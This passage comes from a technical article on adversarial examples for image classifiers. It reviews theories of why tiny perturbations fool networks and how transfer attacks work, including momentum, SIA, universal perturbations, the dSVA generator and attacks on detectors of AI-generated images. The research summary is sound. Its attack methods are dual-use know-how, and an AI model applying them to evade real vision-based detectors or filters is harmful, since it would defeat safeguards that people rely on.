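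The comparison with RobustBench is more useful for deciding when plain PGD is enough. PGD came within one percentage point of the leaderboard's figure on all but one of the ImageNet models, within three points on CIFAR-10 and within seven on CIFAR-100. A gap of seven points can be larger than the difference between two competing defences, so PGD is better suited to a first pass, followed by slower attacks on only the images that the model still classifies correctly.

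## Why so small a change is enough

Gradient attacks succeed on almost every image that an undefended network classifies correctly, even though random noise of the same size rarely changes the answer. Researchers have proposed explanations based on the arithmetic of the models, the geometry of high-dimensional spaces, the training data and the way networks store what they have learned. Several of these can be true at once, but they have different implications for whether a better classifier could avoid the problem.

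### Many small effects that add up

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, who made the panda image, proposed that an adversarial perturbation works by adding up a huge number of tiny effects. Take a linear classifier with one weight for each of the 150,528 values in a 224 × 224 colour image, and suppose that every weight is either 0.001 or −0.001. Its score is the logit of the correct category minus the logit of a wrong one. Changing a single value by 8/255 moves the score by only about 0.00003. If the attacker gives every change the sign that lowers the score, the effects add up to

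150,528 × 0.001 × 8/255 ≈ 4.7.

Random noise of the same size changes each value by +8/255 or −8/255 with equal probability, so most of the effects cancel. The sum of n random signs has a standard deviation of √n, so the score typically moves by

√150,528 × 0.001 × 8/255 ≈ 0.012.

The aligned change is 388 times larger than the random one. With two categories, a confidence of 99% corresponds to a score of about 4.6. The aligned perturbation would reduce that confidence to about 47%, while the random one would typically change it by a hundredth of a percentage point.

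When the weights differ in size, the aligned effect is ε times the sum of their absolute values, and the random effect is ε times their L2 norm. The ratio of the aligned effect to the random effect is largest when all the weights are the same size. For a classifier with only 100 inputs, this ratio could not exceed 10.

This calculation explains well why computed perturbations are so much stronger than noise, but it explains less well why such small perturbations are enough to change an image's classification. Suppose we enlarge every image by copying each pixel into a 2 × 2 block, and the classifier applies the old weight to each copy and multiplies its constant term by four. The image then has four times as many values, so the aligned perturbation moves the score four times as far. But the unaltered image's score is also four times as large, so the same images are vulnerable at the same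 ε. The number of inputs therefore can't be the whole explanation. Dai and Gifford (2021) make a similar criticism in *Image classifiers can not be made robust to small perturbations*, calling the linearity argument informal and citing earlier work showing that high-dimensional dot products are neither necessary nor sufficient for adversarial examples.

The calculation is also only approximate for real networks, because the gradient, which takes the place of the fixed weights, changes as the image changes. That is why PGD's many small steps lowered accuracy more than a single FGSM step did on the network that Mądry and colleagues had trained to resist attack. The linear approximation is probably more accurate for undefended networks. *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2016 finding by Moosavi-Dezfooli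 and colleagues that decision boundaries curve only slightly near natural images. Pixels that are already black or white can change in only one direction, so the real total is somewhat smaller than the calculated one.

The larger gap in the linear account is that it takes the weights as given. It doesn't explain why training produces weights that an attacker can exploit, or show whether another classifier could resist attacks better.

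### What geometry can prove

Some researchers have argued that no classifier could do much better. Their proofs rely on concentration of measure, the tendency of high-dimensional sets to have nearly all their volume close to their surface. Shortening the sides of a three-dimensional cube by 2% leaves 94% of its volume, but doing the same in 1,000 dimensions leaves less than two billionths. Similarly, if the region of image space that a classifier assigns to a category fills no more than half the space, most points in it lie close to the boundary, whatever the boundary's shape.

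Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Spheres*, studied an artificial problem in which a classifier must tell apart points from two concentric spheres in d dimensions. They proved that if a classifier gets a small constant fraction of a sphere's points wrong, the average distance from a point on that sphere to the nearest error is on the order of 1/√d. Quadrupling the number of dimensions therefore halves the distance. The result assumes that the data are spread evenly over the sphere, and it doesn't apply to a classifier that makes no errors.

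Other proofs make more realistic assumptions about images. Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, assumed that a smooth generative model produces the images from random vectors. Small changes to the random vector then produce small changes in the image, so most images are near one that the classifier puts in a different category. The proof limits the L2 size of the perturbation needed, and how tight this limit is depends on the generator. Shafahi and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, assumed instead that the images of a category are not packed too densely into any part of the space of possible images. The guarantee weakens as they are packed more densely.

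Dai and Gifford make no assumption about the data. They consider every possible image of n × n pixels with h colour channels, and any rule for sorting these images into categories. They call a category "interesting" if it contains at least one image and at most half of all possible images. Their main theorem is that, for any c > 0, the fraction of images in an interesting category that keep their label under every possible change to 2 + c√h·n values is less than 2e^(−2c²).

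For 224 × 224 colour images, setting that fraction to 1% gives c ≈ 1.63 and a limit of about 633 values. An attacker could therefore change the label of more than 99% of the images in any interesting category by altering at most about 0.4% of each image's 150,528 values.

The proof treats each image as a point in a network and links two images if they differ in exactly one value. In such a network, any set that isn't too large grows quickly when all the points within a certain number of links are added to it. If many images in a category were robust to changes to that many values, all their neighbours within that distance would belong to the category too. But these neighbours would outnumber the category's members, which is a contradiction.

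No bound that holds for every classifier could be much lower. Dai and Gifford show this with a classifier that adds up an image's pixel values and labels the image "bright" or "dark" by the total. For a fixed number of colour channels and brightness levels, this classifier is as robust as any can be, up to a constant factor.

Despite the paper's title, its theorem proves little about the usual attacks. For the L∞ norm, its bound is the full range from black to white, so it does not rule out a classifier that withstands every 8/255 perturbation. For the L2 norm and 8-bit images, a related theorem gives a bound of about 6.3 for 99% of the images in an interesting category. That is only half the L2 length that an 8/255 perturbation can reach, but the change may need to be concentrated in a few pixels, which would exceed the 8/255 limit per pixel.

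The larger problem is that the theorem counts all possible images equally, and nearly all of them look like television static. A classifier's "panda" category includes all the static it labels "panda", and photographs of pandas are a tiny fraction of that category. The 1% of images that may be robust could easily include every photograph ever taken.

Dai and Gifford also point out that their bounds apply to a person who labels pictures on a monitor. This is plausible, since 633 values are about 211 whole pixels, enough to draw a thin black line most of the way across the picture. But because the bounds apply to people too, the theorem can't explain why a network misclassifies images that people still label correctly, which is what makes adversarial examples strange.

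Networks trained to resist attack are further evidence that input dimension does not by itself determine how vulnerable a classifier is. The CIFAR-10 network trained by Mądry and colleagues has the same 3,072 inputs as an ordinary one but stays far more accurate under attack, and one digit classifier has been proved robust on most test images. Geometry may limit how robust a classifier can be, but ordinary networks fall far short of that limit.

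Another explanation is that an image's distance from the boundary depends on what the classifier has learned. Modas found that deep classifiers have a strong tendency to ignore features that don't help separate the categories, and argued that adversarial training takes advantage of this. On this view, an image is close to the boundary only in the directions the network uses to tell categories apart, and the training data largely determine those directions.

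### Fragile features that predict the label

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) proposed in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that networks are vulnerable because they learn faint patterns that people can't make sense of but that predict the label even on new images. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so the network uses these patterns alongside features people recognize, such as ears and tails. An attacker can then change the network's prediction by replacing the faint patterns of one category with those of another.

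They define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean zero and variance one. With two categories labelled y = 1 and y = −1, the feature is useful if it correlates with the label, so that for some ρ > 0

E[y·f(x)] ≥ ρ.

It is robust if some correlation remains after an attacker has made the worst change within the budget to every image:

E[min y·f(x + δ)] ≥ γ  for some γ > 0.

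A non-robust feature is useful but loses its positive correlation under attack.

An invented example shows why a classifier would learn to use such features. Suppose one visible feature gives the right answer for 90% of images. There are also 10,000 faint features, each with an average value of +0.02 in one category and −0.02 in the other, and each with independent noise of standard deviation 1. A single faint feature is right only 50.8% of the time. But the noise in the average of all 10,000 has a standard deviation of 0.01, so the average is right 97.7% of the time, and a classifier trained for accuracy will rely on it. An attacker who can shift each faint feature by 0.04 toward the other category cuts that accuracy to 2.3%. The same shift would hardly affect the visible feature.

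Small effects add up here as they do in the linear account, but the classifier has so many small weights because of the data. Ilyas and colleagues analyse a related case mathematically, using two categories with Gaussian distributions. In that case, the classifier is vulnerable because the distances that matter in the data don't match the norm that limits the attacker.

Their main experiment tested whether the faint patterns alone are enough to learn from. It had five steps:

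1. Train an ordinary network on correctly labelled images.
2. Choose a target category for each training image, without regard to what it shows.
3. Perturb the image slightly until the network assigns it to the target category.
4. Label the perturbed image with the target category, and train a new network from scratch on these pairs.
5. Test the new network on unaltered images with their correct labels.

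The new training set looks mislabelled to a person. A picture of a dog may be labelled "cat" with no visible reason for the label. Yet the second network, trained on this set, correctly classified 63.3% of the unaltered CIFAR-10 test images, compared with 10% for guessing and 95.3% for a network trained on the original data. It could not have learned to do this if the adversarial perturbations were meaningless quirks of the first network.

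The perturbed images might have contained some visible hint of the target category. Ilyas and colleagues therefore ran a second version in which the true category determined the target, so that all dogs, for example, received the same wrong label. Visible features now predicted the wrong label perfectly, and a network that relied on them would get nearly every test image wrong. The new network still reached 43.7% accuracy, so much of what it learned must have come from the perturbations.

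They also tried to remove the fragile features. For each training image, they started from an unrelated image and adjusted it until an adversarially trained network gave it nearly the same internal features as the original. The resulting images should contain mostly features that a robust network uses. A new network trained normally on these images was accurate and considerably more robust than usual. When they matched the features of an ordinary network instead, the new network was accurate but had almost no robustness.

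These experiments show that adversarial perturbations can carry real information about the categories. They also suggest that perturbations work on other models because two networks trained on similar data probably learn similar fragile features.

These results don't show that every adversarial example works this way. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples from which a new network learns nothing useful, so some are "bugs". They also concede that their formal definition of a useful fragile feature is too broad, because it includes a useful robust feature combined with a useless fragile one. Several research groups published comments in the online journal *Distill*. According to *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), even the groups that were initially sceptical replicated and extended the results.

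### Do other ways of learning find the same features?

Ilyas and colleagues had tested only supervised learning. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) asked whether the fragile features are also useful to networks that learn without labels. They argue that a feature should count as useful only if it helps many kinds of learner, because even a meaningless mark added to the training images can help a supervised network if the mark always appears with the same label.

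They followed the feature-matching procedure to build one training set of robust features and one of fragile features, both taken from supervised networks. They trained four models on each set: a supervised network, a contrastive encoder (SimCLR), a masked autoencoder (MAE) and a diffusion model, which learns to remove noise from images. They then used the same set to train a linear probe on each encoder and measured its accuracy on ordinary test images. To make the methods comparable, they divided this accuracy by the accuracy the same method reached when trained on natural images.

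On CIFAR-10, the contrastive encoder kept 79% of its normal accuracy when it learned from robust features and 43% when it learned from fragile ones. The lowest figures for any method were 79% with robust features and 31% with fragile ones. On Tiny-ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet with 200 categories, the supervised network kept 65% of its normal accuracy with fragile features, but the diffusion model kept only 14%. With robust features, they kept 88% and 86%. Li and colleagues conclude that the fragile features are shortcuts specific to one way of learning and not real features of the images.

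The design makes this comparison somewhat unfair. The images in the fragile set look like unrelated photographs with a faint pattern added. A supervised network is trained on labels that match the pattern, so learning the pattern helps it predict them. A self-supervised encoder is trained without labels, and the visible photograph is much easier to learn from than the pattern. Its poor result may show only that it learned little from the pattern, which could still have contained useful information.

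Another of their experiments avoids most of this problem. They started from random noise and computed perturbations using the three self-supervised models, so the pattern wasn't mixed with a photograph. They then trained all four kinds of learner on the resulting images and tested them on CIFAR-10, where random guessing gives 10% accuracy.

| Model used to compute the patterns | Supervised learner | Contrastive learner | Masked autoencoder | Diffusion model |
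|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive encoder | 18.7% | 60.0% | 10.1% | 13.7% |
| Masked autoencoder | 12.0% | 21.7% | 22.2% | 15.5% |
| Diffusion model | 14.1% | 14.1% | 18.1% | 31.1% |

Even with labels, the supervised learner reached only 18.7% on patterns from which a contrastive learner reached 60.0%. This is better evidence that the patterns depend on the learning method. It also shows that contrastive encoders have their own fragile features, which are quite informative to other contrastive encoders. The masked autoencoder's patterns were barely useful even to another masked autoencoder, so that row is weak evidence of how the methods differ.

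Li and colleagues also found that adversarial examples transferred well between three supervised architectures but poorly between learning methods. Some of this difference came from how they computed the attack. Perturbations that increased the full contrastive loss reduced classification accuracy only from 78.5% to 70.3%, but perturbations that pushed the embedding away from its original value reduced it to 33.2%. Attacking the classification loss directly reduced it to 0.8%.

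In separate tests, Li and colleagues trained supervised networks on the robust training set in the ordinary way and attacked them with AutoAttack at 4/255. Robust accuracy was at most about 13%, and only 4.3% without random flips and crops during training. A contrastive encoder trained on a similar set had a robust accuracy of 0.2%. These results undermine the idea that cleaning the data could replace adversarial training, at least with this procedure, and suggest that some of the vulnerability comes from the model and the way it learns.

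These results don't overturn the experiment with the wrong labels, because Li and colleagues did not repeat it and their own supervised networks learned well from fragile features. Their disagreement with Ilyas and colleagues is partly about what counts as a "real" feature. The fragile patterns are real if a feature only has to predict the labels of new images, but not if it must be useful to every kind of learner. The second meaning matters more for pretrained encoders, because it suggests that self-supervised and supervised encoders have different weaknesses, though not that either kind has fewer.

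### Features that share directions

A more recent explanation concerns how networks represent features. Researchers who study this often assume that each feature corresponds to a direction in the space of a layer's outputs. A layer with 512 outputs has room for only 512 directions at right angles to each other. If most features are absent from any given image, though, the network can store many more by letting their directions overlap slightly, which is called superposition. The overlap causes interference, meaning that when one feature is active, the network also weakly detects every feature that overlaps with it.

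The interference does little harm on ordinary images because few features are active at once and the network can filter out weak signals. Suppose 100 other features each overlap with the "gibbon" feature by 0.1, and the network filters out any gibbon signal below 0.3. An ordinary picture might activate two of the 100 at full strength, giving a false signal of 0.2, which is filtered out. An attacker could instead activate all 100 at a tenth of full strength. The false signal is then 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1, as strong as if the image contained a gibbon.

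Elhage and colleagues first demonstrated this in 2022 with small artificial networks whose features they knew. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that when superposition formed, the networks became more than three times as vulnerable to perturbations of at most a tenth of the average input's length.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) extended the experiment with networks that had to compress 100 features into 20 units and then reconstruct them. Making the features rarer led the networks to store more of them, and vulnerability rose almost in step, except that it dropped when the networks arranged features in opposite pairs. The same kind of network stored fewer features when trained adversarially. In one comparison, the average overlap between features was about twice as high in the ordinary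 network as in the robust one. So in these small networks, changing either superposition or robustness changed the other.

Stevinson and colleagues derived the best attack exactly for a linear network that squeezes the evidence for many categories through a narrow layer. Let W be the matrix that maps the input to the narrow layer, and let w_j and w_k be the directions from which the network reads the scores of categories j and k. For a fixed L2 budget, the perturbation that best moves an input from j to k is proportional to

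Wᵀ(w_k − w_j).

This perturbation changes only the inputs that are evidence for j or k if the categories' directions are at right angles, but if the directions overlap, it also changes inputs that belong to unrelated categories. PGD found nearly the same perturbations without using the formula, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 is a perfect match. When the narrow layer had as many dimensions as categories, the directions no longer overlapped, and all 1,000 attacks failed.

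The same group tested vision transformers with a narrow layer before the final classifier. An attack that made one of them mistake a truck for a car also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the score for "ship", as expected from the overlaps between those categories. On CIFAR-10, the correlation between predicted and actual side effects was 0.89 with a two-dimensional layer, but only 0.16 with ten dimensions, one for each category. Like narrowing the layer, strong weight decay (a common penalty on large weights) raised the correlation, in this case from 0.14 to 0.79.

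These experiments show that attacks exploit overlap when there is a lot of it, but not that overlap is why ordinary image classifiers are vulnerable. The strongest correlation comes from an unusually poor classifier, the one with the two-dimensional layer, whose clean accuracy was 58.7%, compared with 89.3% for the ten-dimensional one. The group did find the same trend in overlap in another architecture whose accuracy held up better. More importantly, Shi and colleagues note that the transformers' adversarial robustness stayed low and roughly constant as the layer changed width. If overlap between the categories in the last layer were the main cause, widening the layer should have made the networks harder to attack. Overlap between features in earlier layers could still be responsible, but the experiment didn't measure it.

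Measuring superposition in a real network is hard because nobody has a list of its features. Researchers estimate them with a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rebuild a layer's outputs from a few active components at a time. Gorton and Lewis trained such autoencoders on ImageNet networks with different degrees of adversarial training. The outputs of the more robust networks were easier to reconstruct, which they take as a sign of less superposition. They also found that images perturbed with PGD activated 2.8 times as many components in the last stage of a network as clean images did. Both results fit the theory, but Shi and colleagues point out that robust networks could be easier to reconstruct for other reasons.

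Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, obtained results that fit less well. They also used sparse autoencoders, but counted the "effective" number of features from how evenly activity was spread over the components. If p_i is the share of activity in component i, the count is

F = exp(−Σ p_i ln p_i).

The feature count F is 4 when four components are equally active, and a component that is almost never active adds very little to it. If superposition causes vulnerability, adversarial training should reduce F. In small networks, training up to doubled F with two categories, but often lowered it with ten, by up to 60%. In a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, F fell by up to half in the early layers and rose as much as fourfold in the deep ones. The researchers conclude that a network with spare capacity can become robust by adding features, while a network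 without it has to give some up.

The measurements may partly explain the conflict. A sparse autoencoder can split one feature into several components or merge several into one, and Bereska and colleagues warn that their count is better for comparisons than as a literal number of features. Shi and colleagues conclude that overlapping features can cause vulnerability in controlled networks, but that nobody has yet established how often this happens in ordinary ones. Stevinson and colleagues claim only that superposition is sufficient for adversarial examples, not that it is necessary.

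A superposition explanation also has to account for the experiment with the wrong labels. If perturbations only exploit the way one network arranges its features, it is odd that a second network can learn from them to recognise real cats. Gorton and Lewis suggest that the perturbations contain mixtures of useful features that interfere with each other, and that a new network can still learn something useful from them. They don't test this, but one could repeat the experiment with source networks that differ only in how much their features overlap. If superposition is the main cause, what the new network learns should depend on the amount of overlap.

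## How a perturbation made for one model fools another

The attacker downloads or trains a surrogate model, computes a perturbation on it with a white-box attack such as PGD, and submits the altered image to the target model. Transfer is never certain, but it can work surprisingly well, and choosing the surrogate and attack carefully makes success considerably more likely.

### Why two models make the same mistake

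The three-pixel classifier that answered "cat" or "dog" can serve as a surrogate. One FGSM step changed its pixels by (−8, +8, −8) and its answer to "dog". Suppose the target is a different linear classifier with the score

s = 0.03x₁ − 0.05x₂ − 0.01x₃ + 5.3.

For the original image (100, 150, 50) this gives 0.30, so the target also classifies it as "cat". The surrogate's perturbation changes the target's score by 8 × (−0.03 − 0.05 + 0.01) = −0.56, to −0.26, which means "dog". The two models have different weights, and their weights for the third pixel have opposite signs. But their weights for the first two pixels have the same signs, which is enough to change the target's label. An attack on the target itself would have lowered the score by 0.72.

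For deep networks the same calculation holds approximately. If gˢ is the surrogate's gradient and gᵗ the target's, an FGSM step on the surrogate changes the target's loss by about

ε Σ gᵢᵗ · sign(gᵢˢ).

Changing a pixel value raises the target's loss where the two gradients have the same sign and lowers it where they differ. If the components of gᵗ are all the same size and the signs agree for a share p of them, the perturbation has 2p − 1 times the effect of a white-box step. In the earlier example of a classifier with 150,528 weights of 0.001 or −0.001, a white-box perturbation of 8/255 moved the score by 4.7. A perturbation made on a surrogate whose gradient matched only 55% of the signs would move the score by 0.47, which is a tenth as much as the white-box perturbation but about 39 times as much as random noise of the same size typically does.

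The most likely reason for the alignment, suggested by Ilyas and colleagues, is that networks trained on similar data learn some of the same fragile patterns. An attack that replaces a pattern both networks use will raise both losses. If this is right, transfer should depend heavily on how similar the two networks' features are.

### Why PGD overfits, and what helps

PGD perturbs an image to increase the surrogate's loss. Some of the directions it finds would also raise the loss of other networks, while others exploit details of the surrogate's own loss surface. PGD does not favor the shared directions, and it keeps increasing the loss after the surrogate already misclassifies the image. Researchers usually compare this to overfitting, with the attack overfitting the surrogate as a classifier overfits its training images.

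*Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models* (Pulfer, Belousov and colleagues, 2025) compared three attacks computed on iBOT, a self-supervised encoder that combines DINO's self-distillation with a task on hidden patches. The targets were linear probes on three other self-supervised encoders, including MSN, which learns to match a partly hidden view of an image to a complete one. The encoders were all Base-size vision transformers. The table gives the classification accuracy that remained when the attacks pushed iBOT's embedding away from its original value.

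| Attack computed on iBOT | iBOT itself | MSN | MAE | DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | – | 85.8% | 71.5% | 90.5% |
| PGD | 0.1% | 75.1% | 49.5% | 85.5% |
| Momentum | 5.1% | 50.5% | 38.3% | 80.0% |
| SIA (random transformations) | 0.5% | 17.9% | 13.5% | 39.2% |

PGD was the strongest attack on iBOT and the weakest on every other encoder, as we would expect if its perturbations overfit to iBOT. The momentum attack was weaker on iBOT but lowered MSN's score by 25 points more than PGD did.

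Momentum changes the direction of each step. Dong and colleagues introduced this version of the attack in 2018. Instead of the current gradient g, it uses a running sum

m ← μm + g/‖g‖₁

and moves the image by α·sign(m). With μ = 1, all past gradients count equally. A direction that raises the loss at many points along the path builds up in m, while one that appears at a single point soon cancels out. The hope is that the persistent directions are also the ones that other models share.

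With random resizing, the attacker shrinks or enlarges the current image by a random amount before each step, pads it to the required size, and computes the gradient on the result. A pattern that works only at one exact position or scale then gives inconsistent gradients, so the perturbation has to rely on more general patterns. SIA, the structure-invariant attack in the table, goes further by cutting the image into blocks and transforming each one at random. It needs more computation because it averages the gradient over several transformed copies, but it transferred by far the best of the three.

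An attacker can use an ensemble of surrogate models by adding up their losses and following the gradient of the sum, so a direction that raises only one model's loss gets less weight. *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors* (2025) used five ordinary ImageNet networks as surrogates to guide an attack that also queried its target, a large CLIP model. Using more of these surrogates significantly improved the attack, even though CLIP had learned from captions and the surrogates from category labels. Because the queries also contributed to the attack's success, the result shows only that the surrogates' gradients were useful to the attacker.

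Finally, the attacker can change the loss. A classifier's last layer is specific to its categories and training, whereas earlier layers hold features that many tasks need. The attacker can make these intermediate features as different as possible from those of the original image, without needing labels. But feature losses don't always transfer better. When Pulfer and colleagues attacked iBOT with PGD or momentum, pushing the final embedding away transferred less well than attacking iBOT's own classification loss. With SIA, it transferred slightly better.

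### One perturbation for many images

The attacks so far compute a new perturbation for every image. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, asked whether a single fixed perturbation could change a network's answer for most images. They looked for a perturbation v with

‖v‖∞ ≤ ε  and  P(k(x + v) ≠ k(x)) ≥ 1 − δ,

where k(x) is the label the network gives to x, and the probability is over natural images. If δ is 0.2, for example, v must change the label of at least 80% of images.

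They built it with a loop over a set of sample images:

1. Start with v = 0.
2. Add v to the next image. If the label already changes, go on to the following image.
3. Otherwise, find the smallest extra perturbation that pushes this altered image across the decision boundary, and add it to v.
4. Project v back to the budget.
5. Go through the whole set again until v changes the labels of the required share of images.

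Each image adds to v a change that helps move that image out of its category, and the projection limits the total size of v. The loop works because the directions that lead out of a category are related for different images, which Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues describe as a geometric correlation between parts of the decision boundary. Otherwise, an addition that works for one image might undo the effect on another.

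Perturbations computed from 10,000 training images, with a budget of ten brightness levels, changed the labels of 78% to 94% of the 50,000 ImageNet validation images, depending on the network. None of these validation images were used to compute the perturbations. For GoogLeNet, even a set of 500 images, fewer than one per category, produced a perturbation that worked on over 30% of new images. Processing the images in a different order gave a quite different perturbation, so each network has many. The networks assigned most altered images to a few dominant categories, perhaps because those categories occupy large regions of image space.

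The perturbations also worked on other networks. One computed on VGG-19 changed between 54% and 74% of labels on five other networks, while one computed on GoogLeNet changed only 39% to 46%. Perturbations transferred best between the closely related VGG-16 and VGG-19, each changing about 73% of labels on the other network. All six networks were convolutional classifiers, so the results don't establish whether the perturbations would work on transformers or on networks trained without labels.

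Later work used pretrained encoders to make universal perturbations. *Downstream-agnostic Adversarial Examples* (2023) made them for fourteen self-supervised encoders pretrained on ImageNet, using CIFAR-10 images, so the attacker doesn't need the pretraining data. *One Surrogate to Fool Them All* (2025) used CLIP as the surrogate for universal attacks that aim to make a model predict a chosen category. It found that earlier methods with a ResNet-50 surrogate had very low success rates against vision transformers. *X-Transfer Attacks* (2025) reports better results than earlier universal attacks on all nine CLIP encoders it tested, both in classification and in matching images to text.

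### dSVA: a generator trained on self-supervised features

A generator is a network that takes an image and outputs an altered version in one pass. It is a compromise between a universal perturbation and a separate attack on each image. The attacker needs the surrogate only while training the generator, and altering each new image afterwards takes almost no computation.

In *Boosting Generative Adversarial Transferability with Self-supervised Vision Transformer Features* (ICCV 2025), Wu, Tan and colleagues trained such a generator against two self-supervised encoders, DINO and MAE. Their method, dSVA, uses a convolutional network as the generator and clips its output so that no pixel value differs from the original by more than ten levels.

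The losses use the inside of the encoders' attention layers. In each of these layers, a transformer computes three vectors for every patch, called the query, the key and the value. It compares queries with keys to decide how much of each patch's value to pass on to the others. dSVA takes DINO's keys K and MAE's queries Q from the penultimate layer, and compares those of the original image x with those of the altered image x′:

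L = λ·cos(K(x), K(x′)) + (1 − λ)·cos(Q(x), Q(x′)),  λ = 0.5.

Training changes the generator's weights to lower both cosine similarities, which turns the features away from their original direction. Each encoder's attention map gives more weight to the patches that encoder attends to most. The idea behind using both encoders is that DINO mainly represents the overall shape of objects and MAE their local texture, so attacking both should affect a wider range of targets.

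Wu and colleagues trained the generator for one pass over ImageNet's 1.28 million training images, then tested it on 1,000 other ImageNet images and twelve supervised targets: six convolutional networks, five vision transformers and an MLP-Mixer, which uses neither convolution nor attention. They measured the fooling rate, the share of altered images that fool the target. The table averages their results over each group and includes three rival attacks at the same budget. CDA and BIA are earlier generator attacks, CDA on a classifier's output and BIA on its intermediate features.

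| Attack | Surrogate | Convolutional networks | Transformers | MLP-Mixer | All twelve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dSVA | DINO and MAE | 91.7% | 63.6% | 85.4% | 79.5% |
| dSVA | MAE | 83.4% | 48.1% | 56.6% | 66.4% |
| dSVA | DINO | 78.8% | 45.9% | 78.8% | 65.1% |
| CDA | Supervised ViT-B | 84.7% | 63.6% | 80.6% | 75.6% |
| CDA | Supervised DenseNet-169 | 85.9% | 41.0% | 52.0% | 64.3% |
| Momentum | Supervised ViT-B | 43.1% | 42.9% | 65.2% | 44.9% |
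| BIA | Supervised ViT-B | 34.5% | 13.2% | 40.7% | 26.1% |

Wu and colleagues' results only partly support their argument that supervised surrogates have limited the success of attacks. CDA with one supervised transformer beat dSVA with either self-supervised encoder alone, and it tied with the two-encoder version of dSVA on the transformers. The two-encoder version was the best overall by about four points, but the table has no attack that uses two supervised surrogates, so the lead may come from combining two encoders rather than from self-supervision.

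A better comparison uses dSVA itself with a supervised ViT-B in place of the self-supervised encoders. DINO and MAE, each used alone, did better than the supervised encoder on every target. Self-supervised features therefore seem to suit this kind of loss better, but an attacker with a supervised surrogate can get similar results from a different loss.

The advantage was larger on six networks with older training-based defences, where the two-encoder version averaged 73%, DINO alone 63% and CDA with the supervised transformer 61%. Stronger defences largely stopped all of these attacks. On eight more recent defended models, the two-encoder version averaged 18%, even with a budget of 16/255.

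Wu and colleagues also varied which layer the attack used. Deeper layers generally gave better transfer, but transfer dropped at the last layer. Pulfer and colleagues had found that the last layer worked best when they attacked DINOv2's features and tested the perturbed images on the same encoder. Both findings could be explained if the last layer contains more model-specific information, which would help a white-box attack but harm transfer.

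### Transfer between supervised and self-supervised models

All of dSVA's targets were supervised, so its results cover only one direction of transfer. Rando, Naimi and colleagues (2022) measured both directions in *Exploring Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Vision Transformers trained with DINO*. They attacked four ImageNet classifiers with PGD at ε = 0.03, slightly less than 8/255, and tested each set of altered images on all four. The table shows the classifiers' accuracy on these images.

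| Surrogate | DINO ViT-S | DINO ViT-B | Supervised ViT-B | Supervised ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 76.8% | 77.9% | 80.2% | 75.7% |
| DINO ViT-S | 0.0% | 12.5% | 41.1% | 51.3% |
| DINO ViT-B | 5.2% | 0.0% | 31.4% | 48.5% |
| Supervised ViT-B | 47.1% | 47.8% | 0.8% | 59.7% |
| Supervised ResNet-50 | 65.2% | 68.4% | 74.9% | 0.1% |

The fairest comparison is between the two ViT-B models, which have the same architecture and size. Perturbations made for DINO lowered the supervised model's accuracy by 49 points, while those made for the supervised model lowered DINO's by 30. DINO's perturbations also transferred better to ResNet-50, lowering its accuracy by 27 points, compared with 16 for the supervised transformer's. Perturbations made for ResNet-50 affected DINO somewhat more than the supervised transformer, though neither lost more than ten points. Rando and colleagues conclude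 that self-supervision increases transfer between transformers and convolutional networks in both directions.

Architecture mattered at least as much as whether the models were trained with labels. The supervised transformer's perturbations did more damage to the self-supervised transformer than to the supervised ResNet-50. But Li and colleagues had found that the learning method mattered more than the architecture. They used other models and losses, so differences in the attacks may partly explain the conflict.

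By far the best transfer in Rando's table was between the two DINO models. The same developers trained both with the same method, so this result doesn't show that self-supervised encoders in general share a weakness. Pulfer and colleagues used smaller perturbations to test transfer among 18 encoders trained with several self-supervised methods, and found it moderate and inconsistent. Transfer was more likely between models of different sizes trained with the same method, but even then it sometimes failed.

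More recently, in *Backbone is All You Need*, Musso, Battocchio and colleagues (2026) used perturbations at 8/255 to attack detectors of AI-generated images. The detectors were built on three frozen encoders: CLIP, DINOv2 and Swin, a supervised transformer that computes attention within small windows. Perturbations computed on DINOv2 succeeded on 28% of images against Swin and 31% against CLIP, while those computed on Swin or CLIP succeeded on only 8% to 10% against DINOv2. Between Swin and CLIP, the success rate was about 56%.

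DINOv2 thus seems hard to attack with perturbations made for other models. This agrees with the experiment on iBOT, where DINOv2 kept more accuracy than the other targets under every attack. Musso and colleagues suggest that its training gives it a smoother loss surface. But their white-box PGD attack, which used at most 14 steps, also succeeded on only 62% of images against the DINOv2 detector, compared with 100% for the other two. Pulfer and colleagues reduced a DINOv2 classifier's accuracy to zero with 50 steps. The tasks differ, but this suggests that the attack on the detector was too weak. If so, a weak attack could also partly explain the low transfer rates.

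*As Firm As Their Foundations* (2024) attacked systems built on CLIP and found that surrogates trained on image-caption pairs worked much better than classifiers with the same architecture. The targets had also learned from captions, so the advantage may come from similar training rather than from captions producing better surrogates in general. *Adversarial Pixel Restoration as a Pretext Task for Transferable Perturbations* (2022) trained small surrogates on only a few images. Perturbations made on surrogates that learned to recognise rotations or solve jigsaw puzzles transferred better than those made on supervised surrogates. This is useful to an attacker with little data but may not apply to large pretrained encoders.

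None of these experiments varies only the training method while keeping the architecture, training images and budget the same. Rando's comes closest, but DINO is its only self-supervised method. It also lacks a second supervised ViT-B, so it can't show whether DINO is a better surrogate for a supervised transformer than another supervised transformer would be. The results show that perturbations can transfer between supervised and self-supervised models in both directions, and that DINO, at least, is a good surrogate for supervised targets. They don't establish whether self-supervised encoders as a group are harder or easier to fool with transferred perturbations.

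### Why transfer figures are hard to compare

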